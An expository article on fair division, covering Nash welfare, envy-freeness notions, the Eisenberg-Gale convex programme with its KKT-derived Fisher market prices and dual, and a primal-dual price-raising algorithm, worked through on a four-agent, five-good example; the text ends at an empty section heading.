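# Fair division by convex programming and by combinatorial algorithms: the Eisenberg-Gale programme, its rounding, and the alternatives

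## The problem, the goals and an example used throughout

Fair division studies how to share resources among people who value them differently. Hugo Steinhaus, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster began its mathematical theory in the 1940s. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) notes that most of the classic work dealt with resources that can be divided as finely as people like, such as land. A painting, a house or a seat in a course is harder to share because it has to go whole to one person.

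Researchers compute fair divisions in two broad ways. Convex programming searches a continuous space of possible splits for the best one. Its central case is the Eisenberg-Gale programme of 1959, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of people's values. Combinatorial algorithms work in discrete steps such as picks, swaps and network flows. The two approaches overlap a good deal, and a precise model makes it easier to see where.

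### The model and the example

There are m goods to allocate among n agents, who may be people or other parties. Agent i puts a value vᵢ(g), zero or more, on each good g. Values are additive, meaning that an agent's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the goods in it, so goods worth 2 and 1 are worth 3 together. Additive values cannot represent a left shoe that is worthless without the right one. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, accept this limitation because richer preferences are hard to elicit. On Spliddit, the fair-division website that uses their method, each user spreads 1,000 points over the goods.

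An integral allocation gives each good entirely to one agent. A fractional allocation may split a good among agents, and an agent who receives a third of a good gets a third of its value. Goods that can be split this way are divisible, and the rest are indivisible.

Cole and Gkatzelis, in *Approximating the Nash Social Welfare with Indivisible Items*, use an instance with four agents and five goods that is small enough to solve by hand:

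| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Good 5 | All goods | A quarter of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Agent 2 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 4.25 |
| Agent 3 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Agent 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

Good 1 causes the difficulty because it is the only good that agent 1 values, and it accounts for most of the total value for agents 2 and 3.

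### Nash welfare

The Nash welfare of an allocation is the geometric mean of the n agents' values for their own bundles, which is the n-th root of the product of those values. It falls between two older objectives, utilitarian welfare (the sum of the values) and egalitarian welfare (the smallest value). In the table, the largest possible sum is 20, and every allocation that reaches it gives good 1 to agent 2 or agent 3 and leaves agent 1 with nothing.

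The Nash welfare is zero if any agent gets nothing she values, so an optimal allocation must give agent 1 good 1 and agent 2 good 2, the only other good agent 2 wants. Goods 3, 4 and 5 are worth 1 each to agents 3 and 4 and nothing to the others, so they should go to those two. Giving all three to one agent makes the product zero, while giving two to one and one to the other makes it 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. The best Nash welfare is therefore 4^(1/4), about 1.414, whichever of agents 3 and 4 gets two goods.

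Of the 1,024 integral allocations, only 18 have a positive Nash welfare. Six of these are optimal, and the other twelve waste one of the three small goods on agent 1 or agent 2, which gives a product of 2. Reasoning by hand does not scale up, because maximising Nash welfare over whole goods is NP-hard. No known efficient method works on every instance, and most researchers expect that none exists.

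The ranking of allocations by Nash welfare does not depend on the scale on which each agent reports her values. If agent 4 multiplies all her values by ten, the product for every allocation grows tenfold and the ranking stays the same. The other two objectives do depend on scale. If agent 4 reports 30, 20, 10, 10 and 10, maximising the sum gives her all five goods. Maximising the smallest value favours agents who understate their values. With the values in the table, the smallest value is the same whoever gets the pair of small goods, but if agent 4 divides her values by ten, she must get the pair. Cole and Gkatzelis stress that scale independence matters when agents pay nothing, since the units may then have no real meaning.

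Scale-freeness was one of John Nash's original requirements for a solution to a bargaining problem. His 1950 theorem, restated in *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (Vazirani, 2010), shows that exactly one solution is Pareto optimal, is unaffected by rescaling the players' utilities, treats the players symmetrically and does not change when unchosen options are removed. This solution maximises the product of the players' gains. The theorem assumes that the set of possible outcomes is convex, which is true of fractional allocations but not of integral ones. For whole goods, the case for Nash welfare therefore has to rest on the properties of the allocations that maximise it.

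An algorithm's approximation ratio is the best possible Nash welfare divided by the Nash welfare it achieves, so a ratio of 1 is optimal and larger ratios are worse. If agent 1 gets goods 1 and 5, and agents 2, 3 and 4 get goods 2, 3 and 4 respectively, the Nash welfare is 2^(1/4), about 1.189, and the ratio is 1.414/1.189, also about 1.19.

Caragiannis and colleagues, among others, define Nash welfare as the product without the root. Both definitions have the same best allocation but give different approximation ratios, and Cole and Gkatzelis explain why the product is unsuitable for measuring approximation. If an algorithm loses a factor of 2 in the product on one instance, it loses a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, on an instance made of ten separate copies, although it does no worse on any copy. The ratio for the geometric mean stays the same.

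### Fairness

An allocation is envy-free (EF) if no agent prefers another's bundle to her own, that is, if vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aₖ) for every pair of agents i and k, where Aᵢ is agent i's bundle. For example, giving two agents one each of two identical goods is envy-free. Each agent compares bundles using only her own values, so rescaling any agent's values doesn't affect envy-freeness either. *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees* (Hosseini, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) contrasts envy-freeness with equitability, which requires all agents to get equal value and can fail when one agent changes her units.

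With whole goods, envy is often unavoidable. In the example, agents 2 and 3 cannot both have good 1. Whichever of them lacks it values the bundle containing it at 15 or more, while the other four goods together are worth only 2 to agent 2 and 3 to agent 3. Deciding whether an instance has an envy-free integral allocation is NP-complete. Researchers therefore use weaker fairness criteria.

Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) allows agent i to envy agent k as long as removing some one good from k's bundle would end the envy. The optimal allocation above passes. Say agent 3 has goods 3 and 4 and agent 4 has good 5:

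- Agent 1 envies nobody.
- Agents 2 and 3 envy only agent 1, whose bundle is empty once good 1 is gone.
- Agent 4, with a value of 1, envies all the others. Agents 1 and 2 hold one good each, so removing it leaves nothing to envy, and agent 3's bundle falls from 2 to 1 when either good goes.

If agent 4 has the pair instead, agent 3 envies her by one small good, and the test comes out the same way.

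Envy-freeness up to any good (EFX) is stricter because the envy must vanish whichever good one removes from the envied bundle, even the one the envious agent values least (Quanta Magazine, *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World*, 2026). The optimal allocation is also EFX. The wasteful one, which gives goods 1 and 5 to agent 1, is EF1 but not EFX. Agent 3 values her own bundle at 1 and agent 1's at 16. Removing good 1 lowers the latter to 1 and ends her envy, but removing good 5 lowers it only to 15.

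EF1 allocations always exist, and simple procedures find them. EFX allocations do not always exist when values need not be additive, and *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) gives a counterexample with three agents and eight goods. For additive values, Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn proved existence for three agents, and *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 2026) lists a proof for four agents with at most nine goods. The general additive case was still open at the end of November 2026.

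Proportionality requires that each agent get at least 1/n of her value for all the goods. The last column of the table shows these shares, and again agents 2 and 3 cannot both reach theirs. Proportionality up to one good (PROP1) requires only that each agent would reach her share if she had one more good. It comes from an axiom for group decisions in *Fair Public Decision Making* (2016), under which each participant must be able to reach her share if one issue were decided in her favour.

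PROP1 is a weak test, because an agent with nothing passes it if someone else holds one good that the agent values above its share. Every EF1 allocation is PROP1, as Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) point out in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, but a PROP1 allocation can be far from EF1. Suppose agent 1 gets good 1 and agent 2 gets everything else. Agents 3 and 4 have nothing, but adding good 1 would raise agent 3's value to 15 and agent 4's to 3, both above their shares, so the allocation is PROP1.

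### Efficiency

An integral allocation is Pareto optimal (PO) if no other integral allocation helps someone and hurts nobody. The wasteful allocation is not PO, since agent 1 could give good 5 to agent 4 without losing any value. Fractional Pareto optimality (fPO) also requires that no fractional allocation helps someone and hurts nobody.

One allocation of the goods in the table is PO but not fPO. Agent 2 gets good 2, agent 3 gets goods 3 and 4, agent 4 gets goods 1 and 5, and agent 1 gets nothing. This is PO because no exchange of whole goods improves on it. If agent 4 gave up good 1, she would need good 2 and at least two of the small goods to keep her value of 4, and agents 2 and 3 would then both need good 1 to avoid a loss. The allocation is not fPO because, if goods can be divided, agent 4 can trade half of good 1 for goods 3 and 4, which raises her value from 4 to 4.5 and agent 3's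 from 2 to 7.5.

The allocation that maximises Nash welfare in the example is fPO. To prove this, we multiply agent 1's value by 15 and add up the four agents' values. Good 1 then contributes 15 with agent 1 and would contribute no more with anyone else. The same holds for good 2 with agent 2 and for the small goods with agents 3 and 4. No reallocation can therefore raise this weighted total, even if it splits goods, but one that helped somebody and hurt nobody would raise it. A practical advantage of fPO is that a computer can find such weights quickly, while checking plain PO is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

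### Prices, rounding and running time

In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets buy goods in fixed supply, and their money is useful only for buying these goods. If two buyers with budgets of 1 and 3 want the same cake, its equilibrium price is 4 and they get a quarter and three quarters of it. When all budgets are equal, the outcome is called the competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI), and the two buyers get half each. A buyer spends only on her maximum bang-per-buck (MBB) goods, which give her the most value per unit of money. If every good in the table cost 1, agent 4's only MBB good would be good 1.

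A relaxation drops the rule that goods stay whole, which usually makes the optimisation easier. Rounding turns the fractional answer back into an integral allocation, for instance by giving a painting that two agents share to one of them. The best integral allocation may be worse than the fractional optimum, and the integrality gap is the worst ratio between the two over all instances. If two agents both value one good at 9 and another at 1, splitting both goods evenly gives a Nash welfare of 5, while keeping them whole gives at most √(9 × 1) = 3, so the ratio on this instance is 5/3.

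Algorithms differ in how their running-time bounds depend on the size of the numbers in the input. Suppose the 15s in the table became 15 billion. The bound for a strongly polynomial algorithm would not change, because it depends only on the number of agents and goods. A weakly polynomial algorithm might take a few times as many steps, because the number now has eleven digits instead of two. The bound for a pseudo-polynomial algorithm grows with the number itself, so it would increase by a factor of a billion or more.

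### Three questions under one label

"Combinatorial versus convex" runs together whether a method calls a general convex solver, whether it uses prices, and whether it rounds a fractional solution. Methods that agree on one of these often differ on another:

| Method | General solver | Prices | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg-Gale programme for divisible goods, solved by an interior-point method | yes | yes | no |
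| Cole and Gkatzelis | no | yes | yes |
| Barman and colleagues | no | yes | no |
| Round robin (agents take turns to pick a favourite) | no | no | no |

"Combinatorial" usually describes the solver. Vazirani informally describes a combinatorial algorithm as one that searches a discrete space and exploits the special structure of its problem. Such an algorithm can find the exact optimum of a convex programme if the programme has a rational solution, as the Eisenberg-Gale programme does. Combinatorial algorithms are not necessarily fast. *A Combinatorial Polynomial Algorithm for the Linear Arrow-Debreu Market* (2012) studies a related market in which agents bring goods instead of money. Its flow-based algorithm needs on the order of n^10 log²(nU) steps, where U is the largest value, compared with n^4 log U for an interior-point method.

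Prices matter mainly for efficiency. The algorithm in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish, 2017) moves whole goods between agents while adjusting prices so that everyone holds only MBB goods. Any allocation with that property is fPO. Round robin doesn't use prices this way, and its allocation can leave room for trades that benefit both sides.

A method can lose Nash welfare when it rounds, because it must assign each good whole to one agent after the optimisation is over. Cole and Gkatzelis still round, but they first limit how much money agents may spend in total on any one good and compute the resulting market outcome with a combinatorial algorithm.

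## The Eisenberg-Gale programme for divisible goods

### A consensus among bettors

The programme began as a way to combine opinions about horse races. Under pari-mutuel betting, the track pools all the stakes, keeps a percentage and shares the rest among the people who backed the winner, in proportion to their bets. A horse that attracts little money therefore pays well if it wins. Eisenberg and Gale (1959), in *Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, treated the final odds as a consensus of the bettors' beliefs, giving more weight to those who bet more. They proved that exactly one set of odds has the properties such a consensus should have.

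Brown and Lin (2012), in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, restate the model. Each bettor has a budget and her own estimate of every horse's chance of winning. Let the budgets add up to 1, and let πⱼ be the total stake on horse j. Ignoring the track's cut, a dollar on horse j pays 1/πⱼ if the horse wins, so a bettor who gives it probability q expects a return of q/πⱼ. In equilibrium, every bettor spends her whole budget on horses for which this ratio is highest. The difficulty is that the bets and the odds depend on each other.

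Patz and Picur (1975), in *Obtaining Consensus Probability Distributions and the Pari-Mutual Method*, work through a case with three equally rich bettors:

| | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor 1's estimate | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bettor 2's estimate | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Bettor 3's estimate | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Pari-mutuel consensus | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Simple average | 0.617 | 0.275 | 0.108 |

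Bettor 1 thinks horses 1 and 2 are equally likely to win, but horse 2 pays 3 per dollar and horse 1 pays 2, so she puts everything on horse 2. Bettor 2 puts everything on horse 1. Bettor 3 expects 1.2 per dollar from either horse 1 or horse 3 and splits her money evenly between them. The stakes on horses 1, 2 and 3 then add up to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which are the odds the bettors were responding to.

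Eisenberg and Gale found such odds directly by maximising the sum, over bettors, of each bettor's budget times the logarithm of their expected winnings. The variables are the shares of each horse's pool that the bettors own. Maximising the same function solves a Fisher market if goods replace horses, values replace probabilities and prices replace total stakes.

### The programme

Let vᵢⱼ be agent i's value for the whole of good j, xᵢⱼ the fraction of good j that she gets, and Bᵢ > 0 her budget. The Eisenberg-Gale programme is:

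- maximise Σᵢ Bᵢ log uᵢ
- subject to uᵢ = Σⱼ vᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ for every agent i,
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every good j,
- xᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every agent i and good j.

When all budgets are 1, the objective is the logarithm of the product of the values, so its maximiser also maximises Nash welfare over fractional allocations. Because the sum of logarithms is concave and the constraints are linear, any locally optimal allocation is globally optimal.

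Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria (2021), in *Matching Markets*, motivate the objective by two requirements. The first is scale independence, which holds because rescaling a buyer's values only adds a constant to the objective. The second is that splitting a buyer into two buyers with the same tastes, who share her budget, should not matter. If a buyer with budget 2 and value u becomes two buyers, each with budget 1 and value u/2, the objective contains 2 log(u/2) instead of 2 log u, which again differs only by a constant.

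### Deriving the prices

We assume that every agent values at least one good and that at least one agent values each good. Every agent's value is then positive at the optimum, because the objective is minus infinity if any agent's value is 0 and finite if the goods are split equally.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend to inequality constraints the rule from calculus that a derivative vanishes at a maximum. For a concave objective with linear constraints, an allocation is optimal exactly when it satisfies them. They attach a multiplier to each constraint: pⱼ ≥ 0 for the supply of good j and μᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for the requirement that xᵢⱼ ≥ 0. The Lagrangian combines the objective with the constraints:

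L = Σᵢ Bᵢ log(Σⱼ vᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ) − Σⱼ pⱼ (Σᵢ xᵢⱼ − 1) + Σᵢⱼ μᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

Setting its derivative with respect to xᵢⱼ to zero gives

Bᵢ vᵢⱼ / uᵢ − pⱼ + μᵢⱼ = 0.

The KKT conditions also include complementary slackness, under which a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. So μᵢⱼ = 0 whenever agent i gets some of good j. Since μᵢⱼ is never negative,

pⱼ ≥ Bᵢ vᵢⱼ / uᵢ, with equality whenever xᵢⱼ > 0. (★)

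The right-hand side is the rate at which the objective rises when agent i gets more of good j. An optimal allocation thus gives each good only to agents for whom this rate is highest, and pⱼ equals that highest rate. The conditions of a Fisher market now follow.

- **The agents buy all of every good.** Someone values good j, so (★) makes pⱼ positive, and complementary slackness then requires Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1.
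- **Money goes only to MBB goods.** Rearranging (★) gives vᵢⱼ/pⱼ ≤ uᵢ/Bᵢ, with equality for every good that agent i buys. No good offers her more value per dollar than the ones she has.
- **Every agent spends her whole budget.** For each good, (★) implies pⱼ xᵢⱼ = (Bᵢ/uᵢ) vᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ, including when xᵢⱼ = 0. Adding these up over the goods gives total spending of (Bᵢ/uᵢ) × uᵢ = Bᵢ.

The converse also holds. In a market equilibrium, agent i spends Bᵢ on goods that all yield the same value per dollar, αᵢ, so uᵢ = αᵢBᵢ. No other good yields more than αᵢ = uᵢ/Bᵢ per dollar. This is (★), so every equilibrium allocation is optimal for the programme.

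The programme may have several optimal allocations, but they all give any particular agent the same value. If two of them gave some agent different values, their average would have a higher objective value than either, because the logarithm is strictly concave. The prices are unique too, since pⱼ is the maximum of Bᵢvᵢⱼ/uᵢ over all agents i.

### The equilibrium of the running example

In the earlier example with four agents and five goods, suppose each agent has a budget of $1. Cole and Gkatzelis report equilibrium prices of $3 for good 1, $0.40 for good 2 and $0.20 for each of the other three. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each get a third of good 1, and agent 4 gets everything else. The middle columns of the table show the value each agent gets per dollar.

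| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Goods 3, 4 and 5 | Buys | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | a third of good 1 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | a third of good 1 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | a third of good 1 | 5 |
| Agent 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | goods 2 to 5 | 5 |

All the conditions hold. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each buy a third of good 1, and agent 4 buys all of every other good, so nothing is left unsold. A third of good 1 costs $3/3 = $1, and agent 4 pays $0.40 + 3 × $0.20 = $1, so every agent spends her whole budget. Each agent buys only goods with the highest number in her row. The prices add up to $4, the total of the budgets.

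Agents 2 and 3 each have more than one maximum-bang-per-buck (MBB) good. At these prices, agent 2 would be just as happy to spend her dollar on good 2, but then the agents would spend less than $3 on good 1, and some of it would go unsold. Prices limit each agent to her MBB goods, and the allocation has to break the ties so that demand for each good equals its supply.

The Nash welfare of the market outcome is (1/3 × 5 × 5 × 5)^(1/4), or about 2.54, against 1.414 for the best allocation of whole goods. If each agent took a quarter of every good, their values would be 0.25, 4.25, 4.5 and 2, and the Nash welfare would be about 1.76. All four agents prefer the market outcome to this equal split.

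Doubling agent 1's budget, with the others still at $1, changes the equilibrium. If agents 2 and 3 still spent everything on good 1, its price would rise to $4 and they would get a value of only 3.75 per dollar from it, compared with 5 from the cheaper goods. They therefore shift some money to the cheaper goods, and the equilibrium prices become $3.75 for good 1, $0.50 for good 2 and $0.25 for each small good. Agent 1 gets 8/15 of good 1, and the other agents each get a value of 4. Agents 2 and 3 must together spend $0.25 on the cheaper goods, but which of them spends it doesn't affect prices or anyone's value. For example, agent 2 could take half of good 2, or agent 3 could take one small good.

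### The dual programme

Every such maximisation has a dual, a minimisation over the multipliers in which each feasible solution gives an upper bound on the original objective. Cole, Devanur and colleagues (2016), in *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare*, write the dual of the Eisenberg-Gale programme as:

- minimise Σⱼ pⱼ − Σᵢ Bᵢ log βᵢ
- subject to pⱼ ≥ vᵢⱼ βᵢ for every agent i and good j.

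To derive the dual, we keep uᵢ as a separate variable and attach the multiplier βᵢ to the constraint uᵢ ≤ Σⱼ vᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ. In the resulting Lagrangian, xᵢⱼ has the coefficient vᵢⱼβᵢ − pⱼ. If this were positive, the Lagrangian could grow without limit, so the dual requires pⱼ ≥ vᵢⱼβᵢ. The terms in uᵢ sum to Bᵢ log uᵢ − βᵢuᵢ, which is largest at uᵢ = Bᵢ/βᵢ, where it equals −Bᵢ log βᵢ plus the constant Bᵢ log Bᵢ − Bᵢ.

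The objective falls as βᵢ rises, so the best βᵢ is the largest that the constraints allow, which is the smallest ratio pⱼ/vᵢⱼ over the goods that agent i values. This is the least money that buys her one unit of value. *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria* (Goktas, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2021) calls it her "buck-per-bang", and it is the inverse of her maximum bang per buck. Lower prices reduce the first sum in the dual objective, but they also lower the βᵢ, which raises the second part.

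In the example, β₁ = 3 and the other three are 0.2. The prices add up to 4 and the logarithmic terms to 3.73, for a total of 7.73, but the logarithm of the product of the agents' values is 3.73. Adding the constant Σᵢ(Bᵢ log Bᵢ − Bᵢ), which is −4 here, to the total makes the two equal. Cole and colleagues leave the constant out because it doesn't affect which prices are optimal, and Goktas and colleagues give the exact version, which includes it.

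With the constant restored, any prices give an upper bound on Nash welfare. Suppose every good costs $1. Then β = (1, 1/15, 1/15, 1/3), and the dual objective is 5 + 6.51 − 4 = 7.51. Dividing by 4 and exponentiating shows that no allocation, fractional or integral, has a Nash welfare above 6.54. The equilibrium prices lower this bound to 2.54.

Cole and colleagues point out that the derivative of the dual objective with respect to a good's price always equals supply minus demand, so gradient descent on the dual raises prices where demand exceeds supply and lowers them where supply exceeds demand. At prices of $1, all four agents want to spend everything on good 1, so demand for it is four units against a supply of one. The derivative is 1 − 4 = −3 for good 1 and 1 − 0 = 1 for every other good, so raising the price of good 1 and lowering the rest reduces the objective. Writing the dual in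 terms of log prices also connects it to Shmyrev's convex programme for the same market, in which the variables are amounts of money.

### Equal budgets: no envy and no waste

Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, called an allocation equitable if nobody envies anybody, and fair if it is also efficient. He regarded fairness as a minimal requirement because it depends only on people's preferences and the total amount of goods. The competitive equilibrium from equal incomes is fair in this sense.

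Envy-freeness follows from what the agents can afford. With equal budgets, every agent's bundle costs exactly one budget, so agent i could have bought agent k's bundle instead of her own. She chose the best bundle she could afford, and so she does not prefer agent k's. For linear values the KKT conditions give the same result as a calculation. Since vᵢⱼ ≤ (uᵢ/Bᵢ)pⱼ for every good,

Σⱼ vᵢⱼ xₖⱼ ≤ (uᵢ/Bᵢ) Σⱼ pⱼ xₖⱼ = uᵢ Bₖ/Bᵢ,

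and the right-hand side is just uᵢ when the budgets are equal. In the running example, agent 2 values each third of good 1 at 5 and agent 4's bundle at 2. Agent 4 values her own bundle at 5 and a third of good 1 at 1.

The same inequality limits envy when budgets differ. After agent 1's budget doubles, agent 2 values agent 1's bundle at 15 × 8/15 = 8 and her own at 4, so she envies agent 1 only by a factor of 2, the ratio of their budgets.

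An envy-free division of all the goods is also proportional. Each agent values her own bundle at least as much as any other of the n bundles, so it is worth at least 1/n of the total to her.

The optimum of the programme is Pareto optimal, since an allocation that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the sum of logarithms. The first welfare theorem proves the same for any competitive equilibrium, whether or not a convex programme describes it. Suppose another fractional allocation gave agent i more value and gave nobody less. Agent i's new bundle must cost more than her budget, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least her budget, because an agent who could get the same value for less could spend the difference on more of something she likes. The new bundles together therefore cost more than the sum of the budgets, which equals the total price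 of the goods. This is impossible, because an allocation contains at most one unit of each good. Since the argument allows split goods, the equilibrium is fractionally Pareto optimal.

The prices also give weights that certify fPO. By (★), multiplying agent i's values by Bᵢ/uᵢ makes every good worth at most its price to everyone and exactly its price to the agents who hold it. In the example the weights are 3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, or 15 : 1 : 1 : 1, the same weights used to prove that the best integral allocation is fPO. That allocation also gives every good to an agent for whom it is an MBB good at the equilibrium prices, although it does not spend the budgets evenly.

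*Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2016) defends equal incomes against a reasonable alternative, the egalitarian rule, which equalises the agents' values after putting them on a common scale. One of its criteria is "Independence of Lost Bids": if an agent changes her stated value for a good and gets none of it before or after the change, the allocation should stay the same. The KKT conditions show why the market outcome has this property in the example. Agent 4 gets none of good 1 and values it at 3. If she stated any value up to 15, a dollar spent on the good would still buy her a value of at most 5, so the same prices and bundles would satisfy every condition. Another criterion is that adding goods should not make any agent worse off.

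### Other utilities

The programme works for many preferences that are not additive. Goktas and colleagues credit Jain, Vazirani and Ye with extending it to all continuous, concave utility functions that are homogeneous, meaning that doubling a bundle doubles the agent's utility. The standard examples belong to the family with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

uᵢ = (Σⱼ vᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ ≤ 1.

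Setting ρ = 1 gives linear utilities. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas utilities, under which an agent spends a fixed fraction of her budget on each good whatever the prices. As ρ goes to minus infinity, it approaches Leontief utilities, under which an agent needs goods in fixed proportions, as with left and right shoes.

The proof that every agent spends her budget relies on homogeneity. For a general utility function, the condition for a good that agent i buys is pⱼ = (Bᵢ/uᵢ) × ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ. Her spending is therefore Bᵢ/uᵢ times Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢⱼ, and by Euler's theorem that sum equals uᵢ exactly when the function is homogeneous of degree 1. For example, suppose two agents with equal budgets want the same cake and have utilities x and √x. In the market each gets half, because there is nothing else to buy, but the programme maximises log x₁ + ½ log x₂ and gives the first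 agent two thirds. Squaring the second agent's utility makes the programme give each agent half without changing her preferences. No such transformation exists if the proportions in which an agent buys goods at fixed prices change as she gets richer, for instance when she buys bread first and wine only later.

The affordability argument and the first welfare theorem do not depend on linearity, so envy-freeness and Pareto optimality hold for the whole class. *Eisenberg-Gale markets* (Jain and Vazirani, 2010) goes further and defines a family of markets that includes Frank Kelly's model of sharing capacity in a communication network. Network engineers call the allocation that maximises the sum of logarithms proportionally fair, and Cole and Gkatzelis describe it as the standard solution for sharing bandwidth.

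### Why linear values give rational prices

With linear values and rational inputs, the prices are always rational despite the logarithms in the objective, because once we know who buys which goods, the prices solve a system of linear equations.

If we draw a line between each agent and each good she buys, the example splits into two groups: agents 1, 2 and 3 with good 1, and agent 4 with goods 2 to 5. The agents in a group spend all their money on its goods, and nobody else buys them, so the prices in the group add up to the agents' budgets. Good 1 therefore costs $3. When an agent buys two goods, they give her the same value per dollar, so their prices are proportional to her values. Agent 4 values her goods at 2, 1, 1 and 1 and has $1 to spend, so good 2 costs $0.40 and the other three cost $0.20 each. In any instance, the prices solve linear equations of this kind, and the amounts that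 agents spend on each good also solve linear equations.

With Leontief utilities, equilibrium prices can be irrational even in a tiny market with integer data. In one example, three agents have $1 each, and there is one unit of each of two goods. The first agent wants only good 1, the second wants only good 2, and the third uses two units of good 2 with every unit of good 1. The prices add up to the total budget of $3, so if good 1 costs p, good 2 costs 3 − p. The first agent buys 1/p of good 1. The third pays p + 2(3 − p) = 6 − p for one unit of good 1 and two of good 2, so she buys 1/(6 − p) of good 1. Demand for good 1 equals supply when 1/p + 1/(6 − p) = 1, or p² − 6p + 6 = 0. The solution is p = 3 − √3, about $1.27, since the other root would make the price of good 2 negative. Good 2 therefore costs √3, about $1.73.

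Vazirani calls a convex programme rational if, with rational inputs, it has a rational solution whenever it has any solution. The linear Eisenberg-Gale programme is rational, so combinatorial algorithms can solve it exactly. For the three-agent Leontief market, such algorithms could only approximate the prices.

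## Solving the programme by raising prices

We can solve the linear Eisenberg-Gale programme by finding which agents buy which goods, because linear equations then give the prices. *Market equilibrium via a primal-dual algorithm for a convex program* (Devanur, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2007) finds these pairs by starting with low prices and raising them until the agents have no money left. This was the first combinatorial algorithm to compute the exact equilibrium in polynomial time.

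### The flow network

For any given prices, a network of pipes shows how much money the agents can spend. Mehlhorn, in *Markets and Fair Division*, draws it with three kinds of pipe:

- one from a source to each agent, with a capacity equal to her budget;
- one from each agent to each of her MBB goods, with unlimited capacity;
- one from each good to a sink, with a capacity equal to its price.

The flow through a pipe is an amount of money, so a maximum flow is the most that the agents can spend if they buy only MBB goods and the total spent on each good is at most its price. The prices are equilibrium prices exactly when, in a maximum flow, every agent spends their whole budget and the total spent on each good equals its price.

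In the running example, suppose each agent has $1 and the prices are $1.50 for good 1, $0.40 for good 2 and $0.20 for each small good. Agents 2 and 3 get a value of 10 per dollar from good 1 and at most 5 from anything else, so they, like agent 1, want only good 1. Agent 4 gets 2 per dollar from good 1 and 5 from each of the others. Agents 1, 2 and 3 have $3 to spend on a good that costs $1.50, while agent 4's dollar exactly pays for goods 2 to 5. The maximum flow is $2.50, which leaves $1.50 unspent.

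A set of goods is tight if its total price equals the combined budgets of all the agents who have an MBB good in it. Goods 2 to 5 form a tight set, since only agent 4 has an MBB good among them and their total price equals her budget. Good 1 is not tight, so the algorithm raises its price and keeps the other prices fixed.

When the price of good 1 reaches $3, the good becomes tight. Its value per dollar to agents 2 and 3 also falls to 15/3 = 5, so new MBB edges appear from agent 2 to good 2 and from agent 3 to goods 3, 4 and 5. The maximum flow is now $4, which uses up all the money and pays for all the goods, so these are the equilibrium prices.

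The new edges carry no money here, but they do if agent 1 has $2. In that case, agents 1, 2 and 3 still have $4 for good 1 when its price reaches $3. The algorithm cannot raise that price alone any further, because agents 2 and 3 would switch to the cheaper goods. The new edges connect those two agents' money to goods 2 to 5, which are therefore no longer tight. The algorithm now raises all five prices by the same factor, which leaves every agent's MBB goods unchanged. It stops when the total price has grown by a factor of 1.25, from $4 to the $5 that the agents have. This gives the equilibrium found earlier for that budget, with good 1 at $3.75.

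### The full algorithm

The starting prices must be low enough for the agents to afford all the goods. If budgets are whole numbers of dollars, a price of 1/m for each of the m goods is low enough, since any one agent could then buy them all. If a good is no agent's MBB good at those prices, the algorithm lowers its price until some agent is willing to buy it. In the example, every good starts at $0.20, and all four agents want only good 1. Lowering the price of good 2 to about $0.133 and of each small good to about $0.067 makes every good worth 15 per dollar to agent 4.

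The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Raise the prices of all goods that are not frozen by a common factor.
2. When a set of goods becomes tight, freeze its prices.
3. When an agent who still has money to spend gets a new MBB edge to a frozen good, unfreeze that good and the frozen goods connected to it through shared buyers.
4. Stop when every good is frozen.

In the example, all five prices first triple, to $0.60 for good 1, $0.40 for good 2 and $0.20 for each small good. At that point goods 2 to 5 together cost exactly agent 4's dollar, so their prices freeze. The price of good 1 then rises alone from $0.60 through $1.50 to $3.

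Throughout the run, the agents can pay for all the goods while buying only MBB goods. Equivalently, no set of goods costs more than the combined budgets of its customers. The only KKT condition that fails before the end is the one requiring agents to spend their whole budgets.

This invariant also keeps prices from rising above their equilibrium levels. Suppose some prices are too high, and let S be the set of goods whose prices are too high by the largest factor. Moving to the equilibrium prices would make the goods in S cheaper by a larger factor than any other good, so every agent with an MBB good in S would then buy only from S. The combined budgets of these agents therefore could not exceed the equilibrium cost of S, which is lower than its current cost. By the invariant, however, their budgets cover the current cost. This contradiction shows that the prices approach the equilibrium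 from below.

### Bounding the number of steps

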